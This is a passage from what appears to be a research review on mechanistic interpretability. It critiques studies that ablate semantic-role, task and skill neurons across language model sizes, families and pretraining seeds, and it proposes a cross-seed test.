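| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70M | −8.3 | – |
| Pythia, 160M | −1.5 | – |
| Pythia, 410M | +0.5 | −1.2 |

In all three sets of models, larger models depended less on their agent neurons. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that roles become more distributed as models grow, and that agent neurons begin to interfere with the task. Time neurons don't fit this account, because ablating them hurt the largest custom model as much as any other and hurt the larger GPT-2 more than the smaller one. Ablating neurons for location or manner had almost no harmful effect at any size.

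The evidence for interference is weak. The 14.4-point gain comes from a single run of a model that scored only 9.6 on agent questions before the ablation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where each result averages five runs, the effect shrinks to about zero but doesn't clearly reverse. The five runs vary only the training of the added parts, so they don't test whether a GPT-2 pretrained from a different seed would behave the same way.

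The limit of 20 ablated neurons per layer also covers 3.9% of a layer in the smallest custom model but only 0.65% in the largest, so the effect could shrink even if the role were equally localized. In GPT-2 the limit falls only from 0.65% to 0.49% of a layer, which seems too little to explain a drop from 9.4 points to 0.8. A fairer comparison would ablate the same share of neurons at every size, or measure what share is needed to cause the same loss.

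In a second analysis, Griffiths and Musolesi ablated whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. The number of layers that accounted for 80% of the total effect rose from 2.3 in the smallest custom model to 21.3 in the larger GPT-2, which they interpret as a shift toward a distributed organization. But the larger models have many more layers, and the share of layers needed to reach 80% fell from 58% to 44%. By that measure, the role became slightly more concentrated.

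Localization therefore seems to weaken with model size for the agent role, but not for semantic roles in general. By contrast, when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned models to remove a skill, they generally found skills easier to separate in larger models. All the models in the semantic-role study have fewer than half a billion parameters, so extending its trend to current models would be speculative.

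### The same division of labor in six models

Two models can divide tasks in the same way without having any matching neurons. Han and colleagues tested this by comparing the overlap between the neurons for 46 tasks in six models from four families. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, compares two pairs of tasks at a time. Suppose that in one model, addition and Python loops share more neurons than buoyancy and emotion do. If this is also true in a second model, the two models agree on that comparison. Tau is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree:

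$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

The average tau over the 15 pairs of models was 0.70 for neuron overlap, which means that two models agreed on about 85% of comparisons, ignoring ties. The average was 0.59 for the effects of ablating one task's neurons on another task, which means they agreed on about 80%.

This is more agreement than the four domains alone would produce. About 28% of task pairs are within a domain, so about 40% of comparisons are between a within-domain pair and a cross-domain pair. If two models agreed on all of these comparisons and agreed on the rest only by chance, tau would be 0.40. The models must therefore also agree on some finer distinctions, such as which arithmetic tasks share the most neurons.

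Some of this finer agreement is probably due to the tasks themselves. Several differ only in whether a sum is written in digits or words, or has two numbers or three, and any model would probably treat these alike. The six models were also trained on similar kinds of text. The reported p-values are too small because each task appears in many pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent. Still, a tau of 0.59 for ablation effects is good evidence that the broad division of labor isn't specific to one model family.

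There is less evidence about size, because all six models are large and can solve most of the tasks. In the much smaller GPT-2, language was separate from reasoning, but the kinds of reasoning were hardly separate from each other. Testing models between these sizes would show whether the division between kinds of reasoning appears gradually or only once a model can solve the tasks. In a narrower comparison, Wu and colleagues' audit found some neurons specific to Chinese or English in all 17 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

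### Skill neurons from different seeds

The studies cited here do not test whether skill neurons recur across pretraining seeds. Wang, Wen and colleagues averaged their scores over five soft prompts, but all five used the same pretrained RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer found highly predictive neurons in two model families, RoBERTa and T5, but did not check whether neurons in one had counterparts in the other. Gurnee and colleagues compared seeds, as did Nandan and colleagues, but neither group ranked neurons for tasks. Han and colleagues did rank neurons for tasks, but they compared different models rather than one model pretrained from different seeds.

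Results on neurons' general activity don't establish whether skill neurons recur across seeds. If skill neurons in Pythia-160M were as likely as other neurons to have a counterpart in another seed, about 32 of the top 369 would have one. The number could be higher because neurons with counterparts tend to be selective, or lower because a tuned prompt might give a task-specific role to neurons that behave differently across seeds on ordinary text.

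The test would not be difficult, because copies of GPT-2 and Pythia trained from several seeds already exist. Researchers could tune prompts for the same tasks on each copy, rank the neurons by predictivity, and check whether the counterparts of one copy's top skill neurons also rank high in the others. They could then ablate those counterparts in a second copy and compare the damage with that from ablating the second copy's own top neurons. If the damage were similar, a list of skill neurons from one training run would be useful for another. If only the second copy's own top neurons mattered, researchers would have to repeat the search for every new model, even one with the same design and training data.
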